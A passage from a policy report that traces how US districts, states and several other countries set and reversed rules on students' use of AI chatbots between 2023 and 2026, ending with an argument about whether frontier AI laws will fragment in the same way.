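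*Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), by the law firm KJK, explains that the statute does not prescribe a policy's content or require schools to teach or use AI. NASBE and Harrison and colleagues both say a district's own policy must be "aligned" with the state's model, but the statutory section contains no such condition. A district could apparently comply by banning AI outright.

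The design addresses several of the reasons for inaction. A deadline gets the attention of a board that had other priorities, and a free model policy helps a board that has nobody to draft its own. Districts can no longer wait for the state while the state defers to them. A board that would have preferred to wait no longer can, but it loses little, since amending a policy takes the same kind of board vote as adopting one, as KJK points out.

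Columbus adopted its policy on March 31, 2026. The district uses Microsoft Copilot as its main AI service and does not allow consumer ChatGPT for student data. Haq (2026) reports in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* that districts in central Ohio were carrying out the requirement in different ways after the deadline, which is what one would expect from a rule about having a policy. It is harder to establish how many districts met the deadline, because the section of the law sets no penalty and doesn't require districts to report what they adopted. The legislature did tell the department to collect data on how schools use AI, but a district's AI use doesn't show whether it has a policy.

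A district can also comply and still leave hard questions unanswered. KJK notes that the state's model policy does not cover AI-detection software, has no enforcement mechanism, and does not distinguish AI that helps a disabled student learn from AI that does the work instead. That distinction matters legally in Ohio because of a Tennessee case decided by a federal appeals court whose rulings bind Ohio's districts. The court held that a student with dyslexia who graduated with a 3.4 average had been denied an appropriate education, because his tools, including an AI program, had hidden that he could not read. KJK sells advice on AI policies and has an interest in finding gaps, but anyone can check its claims against the model policy.

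FutureEd describes a West Virginia bill that would automatically apply the state's model policy to any district that failed to adopt a compliant one by July 2027, so nobody would need to press slow districts to act.

### What Washington required

The April 2025 executive order on AI education gave instructions to federal bodies and did not require any state or district to write a policy, teach AI or use it. Besides the task force and the student competition, Langreo reports, the order led the Education Department to prioritize AI projects in its grants. This preference is a weak form of coercion because it gives districts that want the money a reason to propose AI projects, but it rewards using AI rather than making rules for it.

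Even so, the George Mason brief lists the order among the policies that guide Virginia districts' decisions, alongside the federal laws on student records and internet filtering. Unlike those laws, the order imposes no duties on schools. In November 2024 the department's civil rights office warned that using AI to draft plans for disabled students could raise discrimination concerns. The department later rescinded that guidance, though KJK notes that the underlying statutes still apply. By then, schools waiting for federal direction, as Streator partly was, had been offered grants and a student contest.

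## Reversal: from bans to acceptance to moratoriums

New York City has reversed its position on chatbots twice in less than four years, and Los Angeles has done so on almost the same schedule. A reversal happens when a government replaces a rule with an opposing one before any end date set in the old rule. A moratorium that expires on its announced date also loosens a rule, but without anyone having to change their mind. Officials may reverse a rule because they have learned what it did. Dates alone can't show whether they responded to such evidence or to a change of mood, so it helps to ask whether they could have named a result that would have led them to keep the old rule.

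### New York

New York's first block, in January 2023, had no end date, but David Banks, then the schools chancellor, turned against it four months later. Banks (2023), in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, blamed "knee-jerk fear" and promised that the district would encourage teachers and students to explore the technology. He had talked to technology companies and to teachers who were already using generative AI, including some at a Queens middle school where students checked the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. These conversations could reassure him that teachers were able to manage the tool, but they didn't measure whether students learned more with it. He gave no figures on the block's effects.

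It isn't clear when the filter itself changed. Klein (2023) reported in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* that the department had not answered when asked whether it would keep restricting ChatGPT in some form. That October the city announced an AI Policy Lab (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*), but firm citywide rules did not follow, and schools wrote their own or avoided the subject.

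New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft guidance on March 24, 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, like a traffic light. Staff could use AI to brainstorm or to draft routine messages, but not to grade, counsel students or monitor behavior. The draft covered student use only briefly. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that most student use got a yellow light, which left the decision to individual teachers.

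Opponents had organized before the draft appeared. The AI Moratorium (AIM) Coalition of parents, teachers and students launched in fall 2025. In a petition titled *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, the campaigner Leonie Haimson asked Mamdani, then mayor-elect, to halt student-facing AI, including AI built into curricula. Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* reported that the petition had more than 2,200 signatures when protesters took it to City Hall in April. By late May it had more than 3,000, about one for every 300 students in the system. The same spring, officials put a planned AI-focused high school on hold after parents objected, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026).

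Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the draft drew more than 6,000 public comments by May 8, 48% from educators and 42% from parents. On May 26, Samuels told an audience in Manhattan that "we missed the mark." He said the department had started from the view that AI was here and schools would have to figure it out. He had expected fear from the public but instead found anger, as well as distrust of institutions and educational software companies.

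In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause, according to a New York Daily News story carried by ArcaMax. In their letter, reproduced in Class Size Matters' *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026), they complained that officials had just listed dozens of new AI products for schools, including Google's Gemini, which prompted children as young as third grade to use AI when they wrote or drew. That month officials told the Council that the final guidance would be late, and they struggled to say how many schools used AI products or which ones. In early July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready, except for legally required services and school opening, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026).

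The moratorium came on September 2 and bars, for the 2026-27 school year, software with student-facing generative AI from preschool classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) reports that it affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of enrollment. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. Up to 50,000 high school students may take part in five pilots of approved tools, for at most 45 minutes a week and with a teacher supervising. All high school students must take two short lessons on AI.

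Only part of the March draft changed. Samuels said at the press conference that the guidance for teachers was the same as in March, according to the mayor's office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Mamdani described the draft as the start of a conversation, which is fair, since it invited comments. Still, going from a yellow light to a ban for two-thirds of students is more than a revision.

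### Los Angeles

In August 2023, eight months after the Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT, its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said the district was working on a more open policy. He argued that students with unfiltered devices at home were already benefiting, while those who relied on district equipment could not, according to PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT's Place in the Classroom*.

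He then backed the district's own chatbot, "Ed", a $6 million project that was supposed to answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) describes how it collapsed. Within months of the March 2024 launch, AllHere, the company building it, had furloughed nearly all its staff, and a whistleblower had raised alarms about its handling of student data. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, and prosecutors charged its chief executive with fraud two months later. The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned.

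Ed's failure probably made caution easier to defend, but it can't have been the only cause of the moratorium. In the two years after the company went bankrupt, the district let students aged 13 and over use AI under supervision once they had taken a lesson on digital citizenship. The school board was also moving against screens in general. It voted in April 2026 to scale back classroom screen use, and a June resolution on screen time set up a committee to recommend an AI policy.

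On September 1, Dale (2026) told residents in *How will LAUSD students use AI?* how they could help decide. The next day, at the committee's first meeting, staff announced that software was already blocking generative AI on district devices, which surprised the board members present. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, told Dale that she largely agreed with the decision but did not expect the pause to last forever. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens, who had come to ask for a moratorium, used their speeches to give thanks instead.

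It is unclear exactly when the Los Angeles rule began or will end. The district told Wickham (*AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*, 2026) that it had restricted access since the beginning of the school year, so the filter may have been running before the committee heard about it. Officials told Blume (*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, 2026) that the moratorium covered the current school year. But a spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would last while the district reviewed its safeguards, which could take longer than the school year.

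### What pushed both cities back

New research on learning had little to do with the reversal. Mamdani said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, except research paid for by companies that stood to profit. The lack of independent evidence is a reason to keep AI out until someone shows that it works, but that reason applied equally in May 2023 and March 2026, when the city was letting AI in.

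The existing research was mixed. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) mentions studies in which AI tutors improved learning and others that linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. In August 2026, Chalkbeat covered a study which found that students didn't want to use Khanmigo, an AI tutor. That supports caution about buying tutors, but it came three months after Samuels promised stricter rules. At the press conference, state senator Jabari Brisport said New York had passed its school phone ban after more than a decade of research on harms, and he was glad the city wasn't waiting another decade to act on AI. This is a reasonable case for precaution, but it doesn't mean the city had learned that AI harms its students.

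The evidence for organized pressure is much stronger. That explanation fits the order of events, and Samuels attributed his change of mind to what he heard from families. The result also looks like a compromise with opponents, who had asked for two years and got one. The AIM Coalition still objects to the high school pilots and to the loose limits on staff. In Los Angeles, Blume connects the limits on classroom technology to parents' concerns, as do Peetz Stephens and colleagues.

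The opposition included teachers as well as parents, though teachers were divided. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, contributed a supportive statement to the March announcement, while a rank-and-file caucus in his union campaigned for the moratorium. Randi Weingarten, who leads the national union and had long promoted AI for teachers, called in May for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. It is hard to tell how widespread the opposition was, because people who sign petitions and write comments are self-selected. In a survey of 596 educators reported by Education Week, 61% of those who worked for districts said most parents thought there was too much technology in schools, but that is a second-hand measure of parents' views.

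AI had also reached younger children. The 2023 dispute was about a website that teenagers used for essays, but by 2025 city councilman Lincoln Restler was getting dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program.

Concern about how chatbots affect teenagers' mental health explains less of New York's policy. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the union caucus, told Mills Rodrigo that high school students needed more protection because they are so vulnerable and even adults use chatbots as free therapy. The ban on companion chatbots responds to that worry, but the moratorium covers children up to about 14 and leaves older students with the pilots. City officials defended the moratorium mainly by arguing that young children learn through struggle and human contact.

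Elections also played a part, but a change of leaders can't explain the turn by itself, because Mamdani and Samuels also issued the permissive March draft. New York's election mattered more because it gave campaigners one person to press, a new mayor who controls the schools. In Los Angeles, staff acted and the elected board found out afterward. Party didn't decide which governments tightened their rules, either. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, points out that Mamdani, a democratic socialist, ended up close to Utah's Republican legislature, which had just barred schools from using AI to grade work and limited screen time.

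### The case against the bans, and what filters miss

Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called New York's move a "knee-jerk reaction", nearly the words Banks had used in 2023 about the earlier ban. Like Carvalho that year, Brizard argues that better-off children will learn to use AI at home and poor children will not. Keith Krueger, who heads CoSN, an association for school technology staff, argues in *From Risk to Readiness* that bans move the harm to places where schools have no safeguards. Both men lead organizations that promote technology in schools, but their argument is still sound for teenagers who need to practice with AI before work or college. It is weaker for a seven-year-old, who has time to catch up.

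Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Walker that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and English learners. New York's policy partly meets this objection. A student with cerebral palsy can still write papers with eye-tracking software, and teachers can still use a translation app to talk with students and parents. The exemption covers whatever a student's legally binding support plan includes, but a child with an undiagnosed disability has no such plan. For other tools, the mayor's education adviser said, teachers can talk to the school coordinator who handles those plans.

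Enforcement is the bigger weakness. Filters miss AI built into permitted tools such as Google Search, and Klein called switching off generative AI for a whole district very difficult and perhaps impossible. Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025) reports that many educators said nothing could stop children from using ChatGPT on their own devices.

New York is trying a more thorough approach. It will turn off the AI features in about 38 programs and drop any program whose AI can't be turned off. But individual schools buy most of their own software, and in June the department did not know what they had. It surveyed them, so its list may miss any software they didn't report. When reporters asked about punishments, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy.

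These gaps also make it hard to treat the year as an experiment. Nearly every child through eighth grade came under the moratorium at once, so the city has no comparison group of its own. It also has no baseline, because it has no record of how much AI those children used before. New York City Public Schools is developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the high school pilots, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. But high schools apply to join, so participating classes may already differ from the rest. An advisory group called the Technology in Schools Coalition will make its recommendations in April 2027, before the year is over. By then the city should know whether people liked the moratorium and whether schools complied, but it probably won't know whether children learned more.

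### Who followed

Two of more than 13,000 districts had acted, but together they enroll close to a million students in the restricted grades. Other governments then tightened their rules too, though few clearly did so because of New York or Los Angeles.

Florida is the clearest case of a new rule. On September 17 its Board of Education required parents to opt in before students in public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools, according to Saunders (2026), in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*. Because families who want the tools can consent to them, the rule differs from a moratorium in kind as well as strictness. Fifteen days is very little time to draft and adopt a state regulation, so the work almost certainly began before the two cities announced anything.

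By September 1, a day before New York and Los Angeles acted, Chicago school board candidates were already signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium. Until then, Chicago's schools had set some limits and concentrated on courses about how AI works, according to Tech Policy Press. The pledge may lead to the strictest big-city rule in the country or to no rule at all, since it binds nobody until the board votes on it. Members elected in November take office in January 2027.

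Klein reports that seven states, both Republican and Democratic, passed laws on school devices and digital tools in the legislative session before September. Wickham's account of restrictions "spreading" that month is less convincing on California, because the two new state laws it describes concern safeguards and auditors for AI generally, and the governor's office did not explain what they would mean for classrooms. Before the city's moratorium, Assemblyman Robert Carroll had introduced a similar bill in the New York State legislature, so he may have influenced the city's policy.

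The 2026 moratoriums therefore look mostly like a common response to the same pressure. Los Angeles announced its moratorium within hours of New York, too soon to have copied it, and both cities had been through months of argument over screens. Learning would require evidence of how a ban had worked elsewhere, and officials in neither city cited any. Some emulation is likely to follow, because Education Week describes New York as a bellwether and Klein found that its 2023 ban had spurred other districts. Parents' groups could also spread a policy from city to city, much as TeachAI's toolkit spread wording between state education departments. Testing that would mean comparing petitions and model resolutions rather than officials' guidance documents.

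### What a snapshot misses

A map of school rules would show the two largest districts in very different positions depending on its date.

| Date | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Blocks ChatGPT unless a school requests access | Blocks ChatGPT |
| April 2026 | Draft leaves most student use to teachers | Lets students 13 and over use AI under supervision |
| October 2026 | Bars generative AI through eighth grade | Bars generative AI on district devices in every grade |

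The two cities had similar policies on all three dates, but each city's policy changed sharply from one date to the next. Within six months, events would have disproved both a forecast from the February 2023 row that big-city bans would last and a forecast from the April 2026 row that they were gone for good.

Districts that follow a leader's ban don't always lift it when the leader does. Walla Walla, in Washington state, blocked ChatGPT soon after its release and then convened 16 teachers to plan for using it, according to Government Technology's *Walla Walla Schools to Repeal Ban on ChatGPT and Embrace It*. Milwaukee still blocked ChatGPT in August 2023, after New York had dropped its own block. In August 2025, many districts still blocked it on school devices. A district that copied New York's block in early 2023 and never revisited it would look, on a map from October 2026, like one of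 the first to follow the new moratorium.

The standard way of measuring policy diffusion would hide these reversals. A model like Berry and Berry's, applied to chatbot blocks, would record New York as an adopter in January 2023 but miss the end of the block and the 2026 moratorium. It would also keep counting New York as an example to its peers for three years after the block ended. A better data set would record every district's rule at regular intervals, even after a reversal.

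The next reversal may be harder. Few organized groups defended the block when Banks dropped it in 2023. The parents and teachers who won the moratoriums will almost certainly oppose any loosening in 2027, as Mills Rodrigo expects, even if the evidence by then favors allowing some of the tools again.

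## How other countries responded

Thousands of school districts decide how American students may use chatbots. In many other rich countries, a national ministry or a few state governments have much more say. Whether the rules there are less of a patchwork depends on which students one compares.

If ten countries of equal size each had a hundred school districts, and half the districts in every country blocked chatbots, two students picked at random would have a 50% chance of living under different rules. If each country instead set one national rule, and five blocked chatbots while five allowed them, the chance would still be 50%. Students in the same country would always have the same rule, but students from different countries would have different rules 56% of the time. A family that moved within its own country would benefit. A company that sold its chatbot in all ten countries would deal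 with ten governments instead of a thousand districts, but it would still face both rules.

### Australia: five blocks and one framework

Australia is a federation like the United States, but it has far fewer rule-makers. Six states and two territories run the public schools, and a state education department can block a website in all its schools at once. New South Wales, the most populous state, was among the first to block ChatGPT. *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools even as critics say ban is futile* (Pearlman, 2023) reports that Queensland and Tasmania followed in late January 2023 over fears of cheating. Victoria and Western Australia also blocked it, according to SBS's *Amid ChatGPT bans in Australian schools, educators consider risks and benefits*. South Australia did not block it. Several blocks coincided with the start of the school year, so the shared calendar explains their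 timing about as well as copying does.

South Australia has about 7% of the country's people, so, leaving out the territories, two public school students picked at random had roughly a 13% chance of living under different state policies. The larger divide was probably between public and private schools, because the blocks covered only public schools and more than a third of Australian students attend private ones. AI use was more widespread in private schools, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. If every private school had allowed ChatGPT, which is an exaggeration, the chance that any two students had different rules would have been nearly one half.

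South Australia instead ran an eight-week trial in which students at eight public high schools used a chatbot that the state had designed with Microsoft, with extra filters and privacy controls, according to InnovationAus' *SA public schools trial ‘safe’ AI-powered chatbot in nation first*.

In February 2023, within weeks of the blocks, Australia's education ministers agreed to develop a national framework. They set up a taskforce in March, according to Lutheran Education Queensland, a church schools body. The taskforce included representatives of every state and territory, the Catholic and independent schools, and four national education agencies. The New South Wales education department supplied the secretariat. Ministers released a draft for comment in July, according to the NSW Department of Education's *Australian framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in schools* (2023), and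 approved the final version on October 5, according to the Australian Department of Education's *The Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2023).

The National AI in Schools Taskforce's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023) has six principles and 25 guiding statements. Most of the statements are broad, such as the one that AI should support critical thinking, though a few are specific, such as those on testing tools before use and prohibiting the sale of student data. None sets a minimum age, names a permitted product or mentions blocking. The taskforce called the framework "aspirational" and meant it to help states and school sectors align what they were already doing.

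A state could therefore accept the framework and either keep blocking chatbots on school networks or give one to every student. The framework still leans toward use, because its first principle, that AI tools "are used to support and enhance teaching and learning", makes little sense if nobody is allowed to use them. Education researchers Lucinda McKnight and Leon Furze wrote that the framework prepared the way for routine classroom use and urged caution (McKnight and Furze (2023), in *Researchers: Australia has its first framework for AI use in schools*).

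### Did the Australian states converge?

The states' practices did become more alike, but some of the changes came too early for the framework to have caused them. Western Australia lifted its ban for teachers in May 2023, two months before the draft appeared. By September 2024 many jurisdictions had reconsidered their bans and schools had begun trying out their own AI tools, according to *SA students and teachers trial safe use of AI in the classroom* (2024), an Australian ABC report carried in The Korea Herald. The other states moved toward South Australia's position, and they may have been learning from its trial. But New York also dropped its first block in May 2023, without any Australian example to follow, so officials in many places may have just lost faith in blocking.

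South Australia went further and offered its chatbot, EdChat, to students in all public high schools from the last term of 2025, according to the state Department for Education's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025). Each school decides how and when to introduce it, so neighboring high schools can differ, whereas in 2023 the main differences were between states.

Ministers agreed to review the framework every year. The National AI in Schools Taskforce, which wrote the framework, assessed it favorably in its *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, which ministers endorsed in June 2025. The taskforce found that it had correctly anticipated risks such as deepfakes. The published summary doesn't compare the states' rules or report results for students. One project it lists was still "scoping" possible research into how generative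 AI affects learning.

Australia missed an opportunity to compare students in the five states that blocked ChatGPT in early 2023 with students in the one that did not. The results could have been useful to governments everywhere, though the comparison would have been imperfect because the blocks may have made only a small difference to how much students used ChatGPT. In a June 2023 survey cited by The Conversation, 70% of Australians aged 14 to 17 had used it.

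The taskforce's most practical work may be a project to tell software companies what every state expects of AI products for schools. With shared requirements, companies don't have to meet separate demands in each state, and the states have more bargaining power. Both benefits hold even if teachers in Perth and Sydney use AI differently.

### Restriction: Norway, Denmark and Italy

Norway has a national curriculum, but its municipalities own most of the schools. In 2024 the national education directorate still left school owners to decide whether students should have AI tools (Utdanningsdirektoratet, 2024). The opposition Conservatives proposed asking for clear, age-appropriate guidelines (Stortinget, 2026), and parliament approved the proposal unanimously in May 2026. On June 19 the Labor prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced the government's position.

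Norway's government says students in grades 1 to 7 should generally have no access to AI, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*. Schools can introduce it gradually in grades 8 to 10, once teachers have been trained, and upper secondary students should learn to use it well. Students who need AI tools for particular reasons can keep them.

Norway's government asked the directorate to issue national recommendations, but the foreign press described this as a ban or near ban. Examples are the Reuters story *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (The Express Tribune, 2026) and Stan's *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (2026). Elster's *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* (2026) reports that the government proposed a law the same day guaranteeing schools access to printed textbooks. It therefore chose advice for AI even though it was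 willing to legislate for books. Municipalities will probably follow the advice because the vote behind it was unanimous, but it has less legal force than Tennessee's requirement that school boards write a policy.

Støre's government justified the change by citing falling scores in two international tests, PISA and PIRLS, and the one in four Norwegian students who read below the minimum level set by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As of June 2026, the latest published results came from tests taken in 2022 (PISA) and 2021 (PIRLS), before ChatGPT was released. The scores explain why the government was worried about basic skills, but they can't show that chatbots damaged those skills. Støre also cited research that uncritical use of AI leads students to skip steps in learning. Marti, Rønning and Johansen (2026) wrote in *Kunstig intelligens i skolen*, a report for the directorate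 published that June, that knowledge of how schools work with AI was still limited.

The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, gave a different reason, based on experience with another technology. She said Norway had made a mistake by handing digital devices to young children uncritically and should not repeat it with AI. Norwegian teachers, like American ones, were divided. An association of secondary teachers had long wanted national action, while the head of the largest teachers' union welcomed clearer guidelines but called removing access for all primary students "very intrusive". In a 2025 survey, 65% of primary school leaders said their students used AI.

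Denmark followed on November 25, 2026. Under its new guidelines, primary and lower secondary schools should generally teach without generative AI, and students should start using it in grade 7 at the earliest, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026). The guidelines are explicitly not a ban. In late 2025, Denmark still had only general recommendations, such as using AI when it suits an educational purpose and telling parents about the school's approach, according to Eurydice, the European network that describes national school systems. Each school's board approves the school's teaching materials.

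Students in Denmark and Norway may begin using AI in the school year that starts in the year they turn 13. This is grade 7 in Denmark and grade 8 in Norway because Danish children start first grade a year later.

Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, and those aged 14 to 17 can consent for themselves if the information about how their data will be used is clear. The law applies at home as well as at school and, unlike Norway's recommendations, is binding. It is more lenient in the classroom, however, because a ten-year-old can use a chatbot with a parent's consent.

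### Promotion: Estonia and South Korea

Estonia and South Korea both set out to bring AI into schools nationwide. Estonia's program, AI Leap, is a partnership between the state and private companies. It began in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and a plan to train 3,000 teachers. OpenAI agreed to supply an education version of ChatGPT.

Estonia and Norway disagree less than the labels "AI-friendly" and "restrictive" suggest. Estonia started with students of about 16 and 17, and Norway also wants students of that age to learn to use AI. The two governments could agree on what suits each age and differ only in which age group they acted on first.

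South Korea is a clearer contrast with Norway. In March 2025 it introduced AI textbooks in English, mathematics and computer science, including for children in third and fourth grade. These were mainly programs that adapt exercises to each student, so they are not directly comparable to ChatGPT. The government had wanted every school to use them, but after objections from parents, teachers and the opposition it let schools choose for the first year. Opposition lawmakers had passed a bill to remove the books' official status, but the acting president vetoed it in January. After the opposition won the presidency in June, the National Assembly reclassified the books as supplementary material on August 4. Schools could still buy them, but after one semester the books had lost the funding given to official textbooks.

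| Country | Main measure | Youngest students it allows or targets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National framework, 2023 | No age set | Advice to states and schools |
| Norway | National recommendations, 2026 | Grade 8, with care | Advice |
| Denmark | National guidelines, 2026 | Grade 7, where it helps learning | Advice |
| Italy | Law 132, 2025 | Any age, with a parent's consent under 14 | Binding law |
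| Estonia | AI Leap, 2025 | Grade 10 | Program, not a rule |
| South Korea | AI textbooks, 2025 | Grade 3 | Official textbooks, then optional material |

New York reversed its policy as abruptly as South Korea did, but other American districts could keep theirs. When a national government reverses a policy, the change affects every school at once, including those where the old policy was working. A country with one rule also can't compare different policies within its borders, though Australia and the United States could and made little use of the opportunity.

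National policies vary widely beyond these six. Japan's 2023 guidelines call for special caution with children under 13 and treat AI-written schoolwork as cheating, while the United Arab Emirates is making AI a compulsory subject, according to The Decoder.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union has one AI law for its 27 member countries, but it leaves student use of chatbots mostly to them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties according to what a system is for, and the heaviest duties fall on a list of "high-risk" uses. In education, the list covers systems that:

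- decide who is admitted to a school or assign students to one
- evaluate what students have learned
- assess what level of education a person should receive
- monitor students for cheating during tests

Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, document how they work and make human oversight possible. The Act also forbids systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Stan points out that the Act covers AI used on students but not students' own use of AI.

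When a 15-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot to write an essay, the chatbot makes no decision about the student's education, so this use is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The company offering the chatbot must make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, and the developer of the underlying model has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The student has no duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes.

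When a teacher asks a chatbot to grade a student's essay and the grade will count, the chatbot is being used to evaluate learning. The EU AI Act treats this as a high-risk use, even if the chatbot's maker never intended it for grading. Whoever changes a system's purpose in this way can take on its provider's legal duties. A school that lets teachers grade with a consumer chatbot could therefore be taking on obligations written for software companies.

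The EU's treaties explain much of this division. They leave the content of teaching and the organization of schools to member states and bar the EU from harmonizing national laws on either. But the EU has wide powers to set common rules for products that cross borders, including software. US law similarly prohibits federal control of curriculum, though Congress has not passed a general law on AI products. Norway is outside the EU but is preparing to apply the Act, according to its Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). It will then have the same rules for grading software as Denmark, while each country keeps its own advice on what students may do.

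EU institutions offer advice on students' own use of AI. The European Commission's revised *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) are addressed to educators. A text from the Council of the EU (2026), where national ministers meet, lists benefits of AI in education, such as immediate feedback, and concerns, such as dependence on tools that may gradually erode critical thinking. A ministry could cite it to support either promoting or restricting chatbots.

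### Agreement, central decisions and a shared age limit

Australia's governments negotiated a single text. Only nine had to agree, and their education ministers already met regularly. No minister could impose a text on the others, so it had to suit both a state with a firewall and a state with its own chatbot, which probably explains why it is so general. American states had no comparable body with nine members and a secretariat, and many relied on TeachAI's toolkit instead. Australia has one document and the United States has dozens, but both left the decisions that matter most to a student to lower levels.

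Central decisions produced more definite positions, usually faster. Norway went from a parliamentary vote in May to grade-by-grade recommendations in June. However, these positions differ more between countries than the general texts do. Norway and South Korea took opposite approaches to eight-year-olds within sixteen months of each other.

There is little direct evidence that countries copied each other. The Australian framework cites domestic laws and policies and one of the United Nations' development goals, but no other country's school policy. Danish officials had five months to study Norway's recommendations, and the two countries' policies are similar enough that influence is likely. But both countries were worried about basic skills, and Denmark had its own survey, which found that 44% of students in grades 6 and 8 used AI for schoolwork. Denmark's minister, Magnus Heunicke, argued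 that children must learn to read, write and do arithmetic themselves. His Norwegian counterpart had argued almost exactly the same in June, but both ministers are social democrats and could easily have reached that view separately.

The age limit of 13 is the rule most likely to have come from a shared source. It is the threshold in Norway and Denmark, the age below which Japan urges special caution, and the minimum age in Los Angeles before the 2026 moratorium. In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, recommended it as the minimum age for students to talk with chatbots independently. OpenAI's terms also require users to be at least 13, and the American law on children's online privacy protects children under that age. Governments may have taken the number from UNESCO, from a company's terms of use or, indirectly, from the American law. In Norway and Denmark, lower secondary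 school also begins at about 13, which could explain their threshold without any outside influence.

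## The argument from classrooms to frontier AI, premise by premise

Officials in New York, Perth and Oslo all chose rules for chatbots before anyone could tell them what chatbots did to students. State legislators are choosing rules for frontier AI under a similar handicap, which suggests an argument from one record to the other:

1. Many governments met the same new technology at about the same time without knowing its effects.
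2. A few acted early, most copied a shared text or waited, and some of the most prominent reversed themselves.
3. Frontier AI puts similar governments under similar uncertainty.
4. What caused the pattern in schools is also present in frontier AI.
5. Therefore rules for frontier AI will be fragmented in the same way.

Nobody seems to have published this argument, which combines some researchers' studies of how school guidance spread with others' warnings about a patchwork of AI laws.

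The school record supports premises 1 and 2, but it supports the word "fragmented" less than one might expect. The state guidance documents cover nearly the same topics. The variety came from differences in legal force, since only some states require districts to have a policy, and from thousands of districts that each wrote their own rules or none. The closest equivalent to a district in frontier AI is a developer that writes its own safety framework, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies. Even if premises 3 and 4 were true, the result would be a few dozen similar statutes at most.

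Premise 3 is right about the uncertainty but only partly right about the governments. The fifty states are the same, but the people who write school guidance are not the people who write frontier AI laws. Memon and colleagues examined the 22 school guidance documents that credit their contributors. Of the 491 contributors whose employer is clear, 43% worked for schools or districts and 28% for the state education department. A department can publish whatever such a group agrees on. A frontier AI law needs a majority in the legislature and usually a governor's signature, and lobbyists can reach the legislators and the governor before they decide.

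### Five differences between classrooms and frontier AI

Premise 4 depends on whether the causes carry over from schools to frontier AI. There are at least five reasons to doubt that they do, and these reasons don't all point in the same direction.

A state can issue school guidance without persuading opponents, because a district that dislikes the advice can ignore it. But SB 53 binds large developers, who must publish a safety framework every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Passing a law like that is hard. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a year of rethinking before SB 53 succeeded. That difficulty should increase fragmentation by leaving more states with no rule at all. Differences in wording also matter more in a binding statute than in advice. Reversals should be rarer,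 though, because a legislature can't undo a statute as quickly as a school district can change a filter.

Organized opposition is also much stronger to frontier AI rules than to school rules. TeachAI offered its toolkit to departments that wanted help, and no industry stood to lose from it. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, writes that critics of SB 1047 largely kept opposing it even after substantive concessions. He expected them to be more effective next time because they already knew each other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills through June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Lobbying should therefore make the laws that pass more alike and leave more states with no law.

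Lobbying could also have the opposite effect on content. Legislators use templates too, some of them written by interested parties such as the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of legislators and companies that favors free-market policies. State legislators introduce about 1,000 bills a year derived from the council's model bills and pass between 14% and 20% of them, according to figures collected in *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes 2020). School guidance had only one dominant template, but if an industry group and a safety group each circulated a model frontier AI bill, the states could split into two camps.

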